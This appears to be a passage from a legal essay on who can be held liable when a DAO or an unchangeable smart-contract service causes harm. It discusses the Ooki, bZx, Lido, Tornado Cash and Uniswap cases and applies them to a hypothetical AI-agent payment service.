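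Events soon fit Mersinger's prediction about voting. CoinDesk's *'Fear' May Be Keeping Ooki DAO From Mounting Defense Against CFTC* (2022) reports that in October 2022 a proposal to create a legal defence fund and block US users from the platform failed with no votes for or against. Blocking US users was much of what the CFTC wanted. A second attempt had drawn three votes in favour when the article appeared.

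Her point about authority, by contrast, is much less of a problem for injured users than it was for the CFTC. She complained that the agency had borrowed a rule that courts developed for contract and injury disputes between private parties, and the 400 users would be private parties in that kind of dispute.

### Judgment by default

Ooki DAO never responded to the lawsuit. Orrick called this a strategic decision, since the DAO plainly knew about the case. The law firm Kramer Levin doubts that anyone made a decision. Whoever appeared would have paid to defend everyone and identified themselves as a token holder from whom the CFTC might collect the entire judgment. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, makes a similar point in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. The vote in which nobody took part fits this explanation better than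 a strategy. The CFTC had also barred the two people most likely to organise a defence from involvement in the DAO's affairs.

When a defendant defaults, a US court generally accepts the claimant's well-pleaded facts as true. On that basis, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found for the CFTC on all three claims on 8 June 2023 (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). It imposed a penalty of $643,542, three times the legal maximum of $214,514 per violation.

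The accompanying *Judgment* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently banned the DAO from trading in markets the CFTC regulates and from registering with the agency. It ordered the DAO to take its trading pages offline, and it ordered any US web host or domain registrar that received notice of the judgment to remove those pages, preserve related documents and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki sites. The hosts did not have to pay anything, and the CFTC did not have to show that they had done wrong. An order like this could be the quickest way to stop the agent in the running example, which runs on a rented server. A host might resist, though, because US injunctions normally bind outsiders only if they act in concert with the defendant.

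Jurisdiction was also easier to establish for the CFTC than it would be for private claimants. The Commodity Exchange Act allows service anywhere in the country, so Orrick had to find only a connection between the DAO and the United States as a whole. Votes by holders in the US and the founders' promotional work there were enough. Users suing under state law would usually need to show a connection with the particular state.

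### What the judgment left open

The CFTC (2023) called the result a "sweeping victory" and "precedent-setting". The ruling shows that one federal judge was willing to treat a DAO as a "person" that can break the law. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no defendant appeared to contest this case. The friends of the court argued about what a DAO is and largely did not address the facts. Judge Orrick declined to adopt the findings of fact that the CFTC had drafted for him.

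He also held no individual member liable. The December order had said it was "not clear" that the CFTC could make token holders pay personally for a claim against the DAO's treasury. Erich Dylus, a lawyer, told DL News that nobody had litigated the question. But victims of the 2021 theft were already raising it in a separate suit against the DAO's members.

It is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected the money. The treasury held over $3 million in October 2022, more than four times the eventual penalty, but much of that was in the DAO's own tokens, whose value depended on the platform the court was shutting down. Kramer Levin thought that the people who held the treasury's keys were probably outside the United States and would not hand over the funds. The CFTC could pursue individual voters instead, but it would first have to connect wallet addresses to people, and it had told the court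 that it could not identify them. It had already settled with the founders, who would have been the obvious targets.

It is also unclear how long the software kept running. Removing a website makes a blockchain service harder to find and use, but the smart contracts are stored elsewhere, and a technically skilled user can reach them through other software. The DAO could have used its keys to pause trading, but this would presumably have required token holders to vote, and under the CFTC's theory voting would have made them members.

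### DAOs that answered

Two later SEC cases ended in settlements instead because somebody took part. In December 2023, BarnBridge DAO and its two founders settled charges over unregistered investment products. The DAO agreed to give up nearly $1.5 million in proceeds, and each founder agreed to pay $125,000. In September 2024, Mango DAO and two affiliated organisations settled charges that included the unregistered sale of governance tokens. They agreed to pay a combined total of nearly $700,000 and to destroy the tokens they held. Mango's token holders had voted the month before to authorise a settlement offer.

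A DAO can therefore act as a defendant when it has known founders or a working voting system, and when its members think settling is safer than not responding. Neither settlement required ordinary token holders to pay with their own money, which must have made it easier to agree. Ooki's holders had no such assurance. A claimant who mainly wants money might do well to promise to collect only from the treasury. In the running example, that promise would limit the users to at most $300,000 of their $2 million, so they would have good reason not to make it.

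After Ooki, the CFTC's best-known cases in decentralised finance were against companies. It charged Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx together in 2023, and Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to what she saw as an attempt to send a message (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, 2023). When the agency settled with Uniswap Labs a year later, she repeated her complaint that it was making rules through enforcement (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs*, 2024).

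Federal policy moved towards her position in 2025. That April, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge registration violations involving digital assets unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. The CFTC's acting chair, Caroline Pham, told the agency's staff to follow the same approach. The Ooki complaint mostly alleged registration violations, although Kistner's remarks about regulators might have met the exception. Regulators are therefore less likely to establish who is behind a DAO. Injured users can still sue, since they need no agency's permission and their claims would concern lost money rather than missing registrations.

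### When no human votes

The CFTC's theory depends on people voting, and in some services nobody does. The simplest example is a DAO whose token holders have lost interest. The CFTC would count holders as members only if they voted during the period when the harm occurred, so if nobody voted, the association would have no members. Orrick's broader view would still cover everyone who held a token at the time, because they kept the power to vote.

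Suing the association is harder if AI agents hold the tokens and cast the votes. An association consists of persons, and although nobody in Ooki disputed that the token holders were persons, a defendant could dispute it here. The users would reply that an agent's wallet belongs to the human who set it up and funded it, so that human is the real token holder and the agent is only a means of voting. That seems right where such a human exists and the users can find them. But if the agents' owners are as well hidden as the operator, the users still have nobody to sue.

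The theory fails for a service that one person launches without tokens or keys, because one person is not a group and nobody makes decisions about the service after the launch. Orrick rested his ruling on Ooki's particular history, in which people had passed control of the keys from one organisation to another. He wrote that fairness favoured recognising the DAO because "someone must be responsible". But under the California test, fairness only helps a court decide whether to recognise a group that already exists. Kramer Levin notes that someone could have written Ooki's contracts anonymously and left them to run indefinitely with no one able to change them.

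The running example is one of the easier cases because three humans vote. The users could probably sue the token holders as an association if the votes give the holders real control over the service, as Ooki's votes did over its keys. If the votes only decide how to spend a marketing budget, the holders look more like customers or donors, and the argument that they run the service is much weaker. Even if the users win in full against the association, they might have a claim only on the wallet. To recover the rest, they would have to show that the members are personally liable.

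## bZx and Lido: when the people who fund a service answer for it

The Ooki judgment was against the DAO alone, and no token holder had to pay anything. In two private lawsuits in California, people who lost money sued the investors behind a DAO, on the theory that the investors were partners in a business. Partners are personally liable for their business's debts, so under this theory claimants could recover money from the investors even if the DAO's treasury were empty. In both cases a federal judge let the claims against some of the investors go ahead.

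### Becoming a partner without intending to

Under California law, two or more persons form a general partnership when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". They must still intend to run the business together. Two friends who open a food stall and split the takings are partners even if neither has thought about partnership law. If one carelessly gives a customer food poisoning, both are liable.

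The rule protects outsiders such as customers, who can't see what the owners have agreed in private. Without it, owners could avoid a firm's debts by never discussing them. Owners who want limited liability, which caps their losses at what they invested, have to register a company or a similar entity. If they don't register, their business is a partnership by default.

Courts deciding whether people are partners look mainly for a right to take part in management. Sharing profits and contributing money, property or work also point towards a partnership, but partners need not have agreed how to split the profits. Both DAO rulings rely on *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999) for this last point. In that case, a woman who had helped a friend develop a line of nail polish proved that they were partners in the cosmetics business Urban Decay, although they had never settled what her share would be.

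The words "for profit" also matter because California shields ordinary members of a nonprofit association from its debts. The 400 users in the running example would therefore need to show that the backers of the bill-paying service hoped to make money from it. It would probably be enough to show that fees went into a wallet and that the token holders could vote to share out the money.

### The bZx theft

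Victims of the November 2021 theft from bZx, the platform that became Ooki, were the first to try the theory. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) records their account. A thief emailed one of the platform's developers a Word document containing malware. When the developer opened it, the thief gained access to the developer's personal wallet, which held the keys to all users' funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used. The thief took about $55 million. Funds on the third blockchain were safe because bZx had finished its security work there.

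Nineteen named plaintiffs had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, for a total of $1.7 million. The DAO had approved a compensation plan, but the plaintiffs said full repayment under it would take thousands of years.

They sued for negligence, mainly because nobody had set up procedures to stop one person's mistake from emptying everyone's accounts. Thieves had already stolen from bZx three times in 2020, at least once using a similar email, and its creators had told users that they never needed to worry about hacking. A claim against an AI service could take the same form. The users in the example could argue that the people in charge should have limited what the agent could do, without having to explain why it misdirected the money.

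They would first have to get past a rule that defeats many claims of this kind. In California, people generally cannot recover for purely financial losses that someone else's negligence caused, unless the two sides had a "special relationship". Courts decide this by considering six factors:

- how far the transaction was intended to affect the claimant
- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered it
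- how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct
- how much moral blame the defendant deserves
- whether liability would help prevent future harm

Judge Larry Burns thought that all six factors favoured the plaintiffs. The defendants replied that bZx was "non-custodial", because users kept control of their own assets, but Burns found that distinction meaningless when one stolen key had given access to everything. The users in the running example would do about as well. They trusted the agent with money for their bills, so any mistake was bound to harm them. They might find it harder to show foreseeability if nothing had gone wrong before.

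The plaintiffs also needed defendants who could pay. Burns accepted, for the time being, their theory that everyone who held the DAO's token was a partner. Holders could vote on changes to the platform and could also vote to pay themselves from the treasury. The defendants called the theory a "radical expansion" of partnership law because it gave every holder unlimited liability for a business they each barely controlled. Burns disagreed, pointing out that bZx's backers had chosen not to register the DAO as a company and that a founder had advertised the move to a DAO as a way to frustrate regulators.

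Burns refused to dismiss the case against three of the defendants who had asked him to. They were Kyle Kistner, a founder, and two investment firms, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. The firms said they had never held the token. Burns held that he had to accept the plaintiffs' version at that stage, but he offered to allow some early evidence-gathering about this. The firms also argued that nothing they did had caused the theft. Burns answered that the plaintiffs could sue a partner because they had traced their loss to the partnership's negligence. Likewise, the users in the running example would not have to show that any particular token holder had been careless.

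Burns dismissed two of the founders' companies because the plaintiffs had not alleged that either held tokens or helped manage the DAO. He also dismissed the other founder, Tom Bean, for lack of personal jurisdiction. Bean was plausibly a partner, but a court needs jurisdiction over each partner separately, and the plaintiffs had alleged only that he discussed business with Kistner after Kistner moved to California. Token holders could live in many countries, so users might have to sue them in several courts.

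The website's terms of use did not protect the defendants, because users did not have to click to accept them and the link was at the foot of the homepage, below at least eighteen others. A service that makes its users click "I agree" would have a better defence. The defendants also suggested that some of the victims held tokens, which on the plaintiffs' own theory would make those victims liable for the theft. Burns left that question for later, but it could well come up again because services often give tokens to their users as a reward.

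### Lido and the claim that it is only software

Lido is a service for people who own ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum pays validators to confirm transactions, and each validator must put up ether as collateral. Lido pools ether from its users, supplies it to validators and keeps 5% of the rewards. According to Judge Vince Chhabria's decision in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the pool was worth more than $30 billion and earned Lido about $50 million a year. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, a remote Australian territory. The third's whereabouts were apparently unknown.

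Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's governance tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued Lido DAO for selling unregistered securities and sued four investment firms as its partners. His claim rests on securities law, so he does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but it depends on the same partnership test as the bZx case.

Lido DAO at first ignored the lawsuit, as Ooki had. Its token holders then considered a proposal, which Goverland reproduces, to pay a company called Dolphin CL 200,000 DAI (a dollar stablecoin) to seek dismissal without conceding that Lido DAO was a legal person. The proposal warned of a default judgment if nobody filed anything. Dolphin appeared and argued that Lido was a set of programs on Ethereum that nobody owned or operated and anyone could copy. Chhabria doubted that Dolphin had any standing to speak for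 Lido, since the company seemed to disclaim all connection with it, but he considered the argument because Samuels had not objected.

The judge rejected the argument that Lido was only software. According to Samuels, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, and the judge called these the actions of "an entity run by people". Dolphin said that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, but the judge found this circular. It also did not matter that anyone could run a copy of the code, because Samuels was suing the people who ran Lido itself.

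That reasoning helps less against a service run by an AI agent. If the agent has no staff and only it can spend from its wallet, its backers could make Dolphin's argument more strongly. The running example falls in between, because it has no known employees but three people vote. The users' case would depend on how much those votes control.

The investors argued that Lido was nothing like a partnership, not that it was just software. Partners normally choose who joins them, they said, whereas anyone could buy Lido's tokens. Chhabria replied that partners may change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had evidently done so when they designed Lido around tradable tokens. Two of the firms added that each partner must have ultimate control of the business. Chhabria held that the partnership as a whole must have control, but that each partner needs only a right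 to share in it.

Samuels claimed that only token holders with the capacity to "meaningfully participate" in running Lido were partners, whereas the bZx plaintiffs had claimed that every token holder was. The narrower claim also protected him, since he had held tokens himself and the investors were already arguing that he shared the blame.

The judge then considered the four firms in turn. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of all those created, and Lido's website credited it with research and code. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. He readily treated both as possible partners. Dragonfly was a closer case. It had spent $25 million, voted for Lido to sell it more tokens, and said it looked forward to "being more active in governance". He dismissed only Robot Ventures. It had joined others in buying 30 million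 tokens, and one of its founders had praised Lido, but Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance or said it would.

It is unclear whether a large stake is enough by itself. The size of Andreessen Horowitz's purchase helped persuade Chhabria that the firm was capable of participating, but he also relied on what it had said and done. In the running example, a 20% holder who never votes could participate but has not. That holder would be a partner under the bZx theory, but the users would be wise to find something the holder said or did as well if they rely on the Lido theory.

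### Where the two cases stand

Both judges were deciding motions to dismiss, for which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so neither found that anyone actually was a partner. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against hasty conclusions from the bZx ruling for this reason. Chhabria said that the evidence might show a partnership of only Lido's founders, or one that included every token holder.

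Burns gave the bZx plaintiffs until April 2023 to amend their complaint. There is no known later judgment on whether anyone was negligent. *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, Matsumura and Hopkins's comparison of the DAO cases, was written after the Lido decision and still cites only the 2023 ruling for bZx.

The parties in the Lido case later argued about whether it belonged in court. Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, reports a September 2025 ruling that any right to move the case to private arbitration had lapsed because nobody had raised it until the case had been running for many months. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California, reached the same result the next month in a separate case about Compound, a lending service also governed by a DAO. Andreessen Horowitz had litigated that case for twenty months before asking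 for arbitration.

These rulings matter to small claimants because arbitration agreements usually rule out class actions, and few people would pay a lawyer to recover $5,000 on their own. The rulings do not address who is a partner, and no DAO investor is known to have lost a trial on that question.

### Making active participants liable for everything

If other courts follow the Lido ruling, funders who take part in running a service will be jointly and severally liable for the harm it does, and passive funders will owe nothing. California generally requires claimants to exhaust a partnership's property before they collect from a partner, so the users in the example would first collect from the $300,000 wallet. They could then demand the remaining $1.7 million from any one of the three voters whom the court counted as a partner.

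If the voter who paid recovered equal shares from the other two, each of the three would bear about $567,000. But if the others were anonymous or had no money, the one who paid would bear the whole loss. The rule therefore protects users well, at the expense of whichever partner is easiest to find.

That can be fair in an ordinary partnership, whose members usually know each other and can refuse to work with someone reckless or broke. Token holders have no such choice, because anyone can buy in. The amount a person owes also has little to do with their role. A voter with 1% of the tokens could owe as much as one with 20%.

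### Making every funder pay a share

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a different rule for ordinary companies in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company injured people and could not pay them in full, each shareholder would pay part of the shortfall in proportion to their shares, with no upper limit.

Hansmann and Kraakman argued that limited liability lets shareholders profit from risks while strangers bear part of the cost. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or demand security, but an accident victim never had the chance to negotiate. If shareholders had to cover damages the company couldn't pay, they would pay less for shares in dangerous companies, and managers would have a reason to take care or buy insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman preferred proportional liability to joint and several liability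 because, under it, a shareholder's exposure would not depend on how rich the other shareholders were.

In the running example, the 20% holder would owe $340,000. The other forty-nine would owe $1.36 million together, or about $27,800 each on average, and someone with 0.1% would owe $1,700. They would owe these amounts whether or not they voted.

Under this fairer rule, the users would have to find many more people to recover everything they lost. If they could identify only the three voters, who together hold 40% of the tokens, they could collect $680,000 from them and $300,000 from the wallet, or 49% of their losses.

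Tokens also change hands quickly, and holders would sell as soon as they heard about a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman foresaw this problem with shares, and their main answer was to hold liable whoever owned shares when victims filed their claims or, if earlier, when managers realised that claims were very likely. A DAO may have no managers, but its blockchain records how many tokens each wallet held at any moment, so a court could instead hold liable whoever owned tokens at the time of the loss.

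California similarly made shareholders liable for a proportional part of their company's debts until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein (2003) studied share prices around the change to limited liability and found no sign that it made shares more valuable. Investors can evidently accept proportional liability, at least in ordinary companies with fairly predictable debts. A token holder might be more nervous about an AI agent that could lose far more than anyone had invested in it.

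Critics of the 1991 proposal raised two problems that are worse for tokens. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that a court would often lack jurisdiction over shareholders in other states, which is why Tom Bean was removed from the bZx case. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares would end up with investors whom courts could not reach. Tokens could end up in anonymous wallets or with holders abroad.

### Making only those in control pay

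A third option is to hold liable only the funders who had the power to stop the service. This has some intuitive appeal because it targets people who could have prevented the harm and spares a small holder whose vote would have changed nothing. The United States has tried versions of this rule on banks that lend to polluters.

Superfund, a federal law passed in 1980, makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up, without proof of fault and often jointly and severally. A bank with a mortgage on a factory has a kind of ownership, so Congress exempted lenders who held such ownership mainly to secure a loan and did not participate in management. It was hard to decide what counted as participation.

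*United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) concerned a lender that had financed a cloth-printing firm in Georgia. The firm went bankrupt and left drums of toxic chemicals behind. A federal appeals court said that a lender could be liable if its role in a firm's finances was large enough to let it influence how the firm handled hazardous waste, even if it never used that influence. Bankers protested that this could make them pay for pollution they had nothing to do with, and warned that they would stop lending to whole industries. The same year, another appeals court said that a lender must have actually taken some part in management to be liable. The Environmental Protection Agency then issued a rule more favourable to lenders, which a third court struck down in 1994.

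For a few years, a test based on a lender's mere power over the borrower had support in the courts. In 1996 Congress replaced it with one that depends on using that power. A lender now loses the exemption only if it actually participates in management, for example by taking over decisions about environmental compliance. The statute excludes from participation "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control". Lenders can also inspect a site or require a borrower to obey environmental law without becoming liable.

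A power test would be even harder to apply to DAOs. If shutting down the agent in the example takes a majority of all tokens, no single holder can do it, and the three voters together hold at most 60%. If it takes only a majority of the votes cast, a 20% holder could outvote the other two whenever those two hold less than 20% together, so power would depend on who else voted. Actual control is easier to prove, since the blockchain shows, for example, who voted against a cap on the agent's payments.

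An economic argument also favors focusing on control. Rohan Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) showed that making lenders pay for accidents can make accidents more frequent. A lender that expects to pay after an accident charges more interest to compensate. The borrower then keeps less of the profit when nothing goes wrong, and so has less reason to be careful. The result assumes that the lender can't see how careful the borrower is. A funder who can set an agent's spending limits is better placed to reduce the risk, and making that funder liable should lead to better limits.

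Exempting passive token holders is harder to justify than exempting lenders, however, because a token holder may share in the profits from a risky strategy, while a bank gets only its interest. A polluted site also usually had an owner or operator whom the government could pursue before the lender. In the running example, the users can't find the operator, so if passive holders are exempt and nobody directed the agent, there may be no one left to compensate the users.

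The results for the running example, once the wallet is empty, are as follows.

| Who is liable | A voter with 1% of the tokens | The 20% holder, if they never vote |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants, for the whole loss | Up to $1.7 million if their part in governance was meaningful | Probably nothing |
| Every holder, for the whole loss | Up to $1.7 million | Up to $1.7 million |
| Every holder, in proportion to tokens | $17,000 | $340,000 |
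| Anyone with the power to stop the agent | Up to $1.7 million if their vote could have decided the matter | Up to $1.7 million if their vote could have decided the matter |
| Only those who actually directed the agent | Up to $1.7 million if they helped direct it | Nothing |

### How funders would respond

The Lido ruling alarmed investors. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, says in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions* that even posting in a forum could make a DAO member liable for what other members do. This seems overstated, since Robot Ventures was dismissed from the case even though it had bought tokens and its founder had publicly praised Lido. DL News reports a more moderate view, that the decision only lets the case continue and sets no precedent.

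*Samuels v. Lido DAO*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raises a more serious objection. Part of the case against the investors is that they intended to be active, and a defendant cannot disprove its intentions before the evidence stage. Defendants who lose a motion to dismiss often settle to avoid the cost of continuing. Investors may therefore pay under a legal theory that no court ever confirms, and they get little protection from the fact that the ruling isn't a precedent.

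Small holders have a different worry. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, doubts that courts can separate big investors from other holders with voting tokens. He also says people will hesitate to buy tokens if they might take on unlimited liability for a DAO's past conduct. California law already reduces that risk, since a new partner is not personally liable for what the partnership owed before they joined. Proportional liability would reduce the risk further, because a small holder would owe only a small share. But even a small share of a very large loss could be ruinous, so some people would still have reason not to buy.

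Rules that base liability on participation also discourage voting, as the silence of Ooki's token holders suggested. Legislators could copy the protections that lenders received in 1996 and provide that nobody becomes liable by voting to add a safeguard or shut a service down. They could also make passive holders pay a proportional share while leaving those who directed the service liable for everything. In the example, a voter who helped block a payment cap could owe $1.7 million, and a 20% holder who never voted could owe up to $340,000 instead of nothing. This combination seems better than any of the three rules alone, though no legislature appears to have tried it on a DAO.

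Anonymous wallets would weaken all of these rules, but perhaps less than one might expect. Professional investors often announce their investments for publicity, which is largely how Samuels knew whom to sue. Many small holders buy through exchanges that check their identity, and a court could order an exchange to name them. The funders most likely to escape liability are those who hid their identities from the start. A large holder could also spread tokens over a hundred wallets to look like many small holders. That would help under a rule that exempts small holders, but under proportional liability the holder would owe the same total if claimants could link the wallets.

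Investors can also protect themselves openly. Matsumura and Hopkins recommend registering a legal entity for the DAO, buying insurance for its token holders, and holding tokens through a structure with limited liability. Their law firm developed one such insurance product, so they are not neutral about it. Insurance would at least leave money for victims, though, while limited liability structures may leave none. If each of the fifty holders in the example put their tokens into a separate company with no other assets, the users could win against all fifty companies and still collect little beyond the $300,000 in the wallet. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would avoid this by making the owners of those companies liable as shareholders.

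## Tornado Cash and Uniswap: software that runs without its makers

In the DAO cases, someone could always change how the service ran, even if doing so required a vote. Other services run on code that nobody can change or stop, including the programmers who wrote it. When such a service does harm, its makers can truthfully say that they could not have intervened. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have given that defense very different weight.

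### Contracts with and without a key

The owners of many smart contracts keep a key that can change or pause the code, as bZx's founders did. The holder can use the key to repair a fault or halt a theft, and a court can order the holder to act. The key also puts users at risk, because a thief who obtains it has the same powers, as happened at bZx.

An unchangeable, or "immutable", contract has no such key, either because the programmers never included one or because they permanently gave it up. The code stays on the blockchain and does the same thing for everyone who sends it a valid instruction. Users don't have to trust an owner, but no one can fix mistakes in the code. Many services combine both kinds of contract, so their makers may control some parts and not others.

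### Why the Treasury could not sanction the code

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Judge Don Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) explains how it works. A user deposits a fixed amount, say 100 ether, into a pool and receives a secret password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. The public ledger shows both transfers, but if many people have deposited 100 ether, an observer can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal.

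Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other programmers put the Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. In 2020 they gave up control of the pools in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable.

Some people used the pools for ordinary privacy, including one who wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it, and six users sued the Treasury over the listing.

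The Treasury had relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable pools were not property. Judge Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

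The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which list contracts and services as kinds of property. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, whereas a user of the pools deals only with code. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. But a vending machine has an owner who can restock, unplug or remove it, and nobody had that control over the pools. Willett thought the pools were not services either, because a service involves human effort, and called them tools that people use in providing one.

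He did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation, and his ruling does not protect contracts that somebody can still change. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the Treasury's sanctioning authority, but said only Congress could fix the statute, which predates the modern internet. The Treasury lifted all its Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

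This decision settles what the Treasury may block, but not whether programmers are liable for releasing the code. Being unable to stop the code doesn't by itself rule out liability, since someone who pushes a boulder down a hill can't stop it either and is still liable for pushing it. The decision also doesn't put the $300,000 in the running example out of reach, because money in a wallet can be owned, and whoever has the key can keep others out.

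### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

A Dutch court had by then convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court's English summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), reports that thieves used the service to launder $1.2 billion in ether from at least 36 thefts. Pertsev argued that users were responsible for how they used Tornado Cash and that its design left him unable to prevent abuse. The judges answered that it worked the way its founders had built it, and that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in.

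They found that he knew about the laundering, partly because it is common knowledge that criminals use mixers. He had also been active in chat groups whose members discussed thefts and stolen ether arriving in Tornado Cash. Blockworks quotes a translated passage saying that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that deposits came from crime. Dutch criminal law treats this as a form of intent, so prosecutors did not have to show that he knew about each deposit in advance.

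The court's reasoning on control is severe, since it treats the lack of an off switch as part of the offence. But Pertsev kept developing the project until his arrest in August 2022, and the court thought each addition made users harder to trace. It is less clear how the judges would have treated a programmer who published the pools in 2019 and never touched them again.

Pertsev appealed within days, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024) reports, and the appeal still appears to be pending. His lawyer called the Fifth Circuit's decision "relevant" in DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from 'relevant' Tornado Cash ruling*. But that decision may not help him much, because the Dutch judges did not need to think that anyone owned the pools to blame him for making them.

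Prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm argued that he never had custody of anyone's funds. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in September 2024, holding that a business can transmit money without controlling it. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the allegation that Storm had failed to register the business and argued instead that he knew criminal money was passing through it. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two charges.

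Juries do not give reasons, so it is hard to tell from the verdict how much Storm's lack of control mattered to the jurors. He has asked Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. yyctrader reports in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* that, at a hearing in April 2026, Storm's lawyers argued that work on a service that never held users' money was lawful, while prosecutors said he had profited from laundering.

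Prosecutors allege in the sanctions charge that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury listed it, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. This requires that he still had something to operate. He could not control the pools, but the founders had also built a website through which people used them. The two sides still disagree about what the website did. In Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, the head of the DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm, accuses prosecutors of misrepresenting how a user interface works.

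Failla had not ruled by late August 2026, when she moved the retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). The existing conviction carries up to five years in prison.

### Uniswap and the buyers of fraudulent tokens

The same judge also decided the leading civil case. Uniswap is an exchange made of unchangeable smart contracts, on which anyone can open a market for a new token without giving a name. As Failla's opinion in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2023) explains, each market is a pool of two tokens, and the contract sets the price by keeping the product of the two quantities constant:

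$$x \times y = k$$

Suppose an issuer opens a pool with 50 ether and 1 million new tokens, so that *k* is 50 million. Buyers then put in another 50 ether. The pool now holds 100 ether, so it must hold 500,000 tokens, and the buyers receive the other 500,000. Ignoring fees, the price of a token has quadrupled, from 0.00005 to 0.0002 ether. If the issuer withdraws everything in the pool, they leave with 100 ether, twice what they put in, and the buyers have tokens they can't sell. Traders call this a rug pull, and the exchange's code works as its programmers intended at every step of it.

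Nessa Risley and five others lost money on tokens that they said were frauds of this and similar kinds. They could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the exchange; its chief executive, Hayden Adams; a related foundation; and the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. The plaintiffs said that the investment firms, which had bought shares in Labs, had also helped write the code and held enough governance tokens to share control of the exchange.

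One of their claims relied on a law that lets people cancel contracts made in breach of securities rules. Failla held that the defendants had written only a general framework, which people could use lawfully, and that the fraud lay in how the issuers used it. Another claim relied on a law that makes sellers of unregistered securities liable. She held that writing the code that carries out a sale does not make someone the seller, just as the New York Stock Exchange does not sell the shares that people trade there. Adams's tweets about the platform's security were too remote from the purchase of any particular token to make him a seller.

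The plaintiffs also claimed that Adams and the investors were liable because they controlled Labs. This claim failed because it required a securities violation by Labs, and there was none. Failla therefore never decided whether the investors had control, and her ruling does not conflict with the later Lido decision that active investors might be partners.

In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with the trial judge on the federal claims and sent the state-law claims back to her. The order does not set a precedent. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against the investors and accused Labs and Adams of helping the issuers commit fraud. They alleged that about 98% of the tokens traded through Uniswap's website were scams, according to *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Croke Fairchild.

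Failla dismissed this version for good on 2 March 2026. Under New York law, someone who aids a fraud is liable only if they actually knew about it and gave substantial assistance. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims Against Creators* reports that the plaintiffs had pointed to warnings on social media and a study of scam tokens, but that neither showed the defendants knew of the frauds in question. Failla also held that creating a place where fraud could happen did not amount to assisting it. Croke Fairchild compares her reasoning to *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their platforms.

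### What the courts relied on

Whether the makers could change the code was decisive in *Van Loon*. It probably mattered less in the Uniswap case. Croke Fairchild credits Uniswap's unchangeable design for the result, but Failla compared Uniswap to the stock exchange and to payment apps such as Venmo, whose owners can change them. In both comparisons, a third party does the harm.

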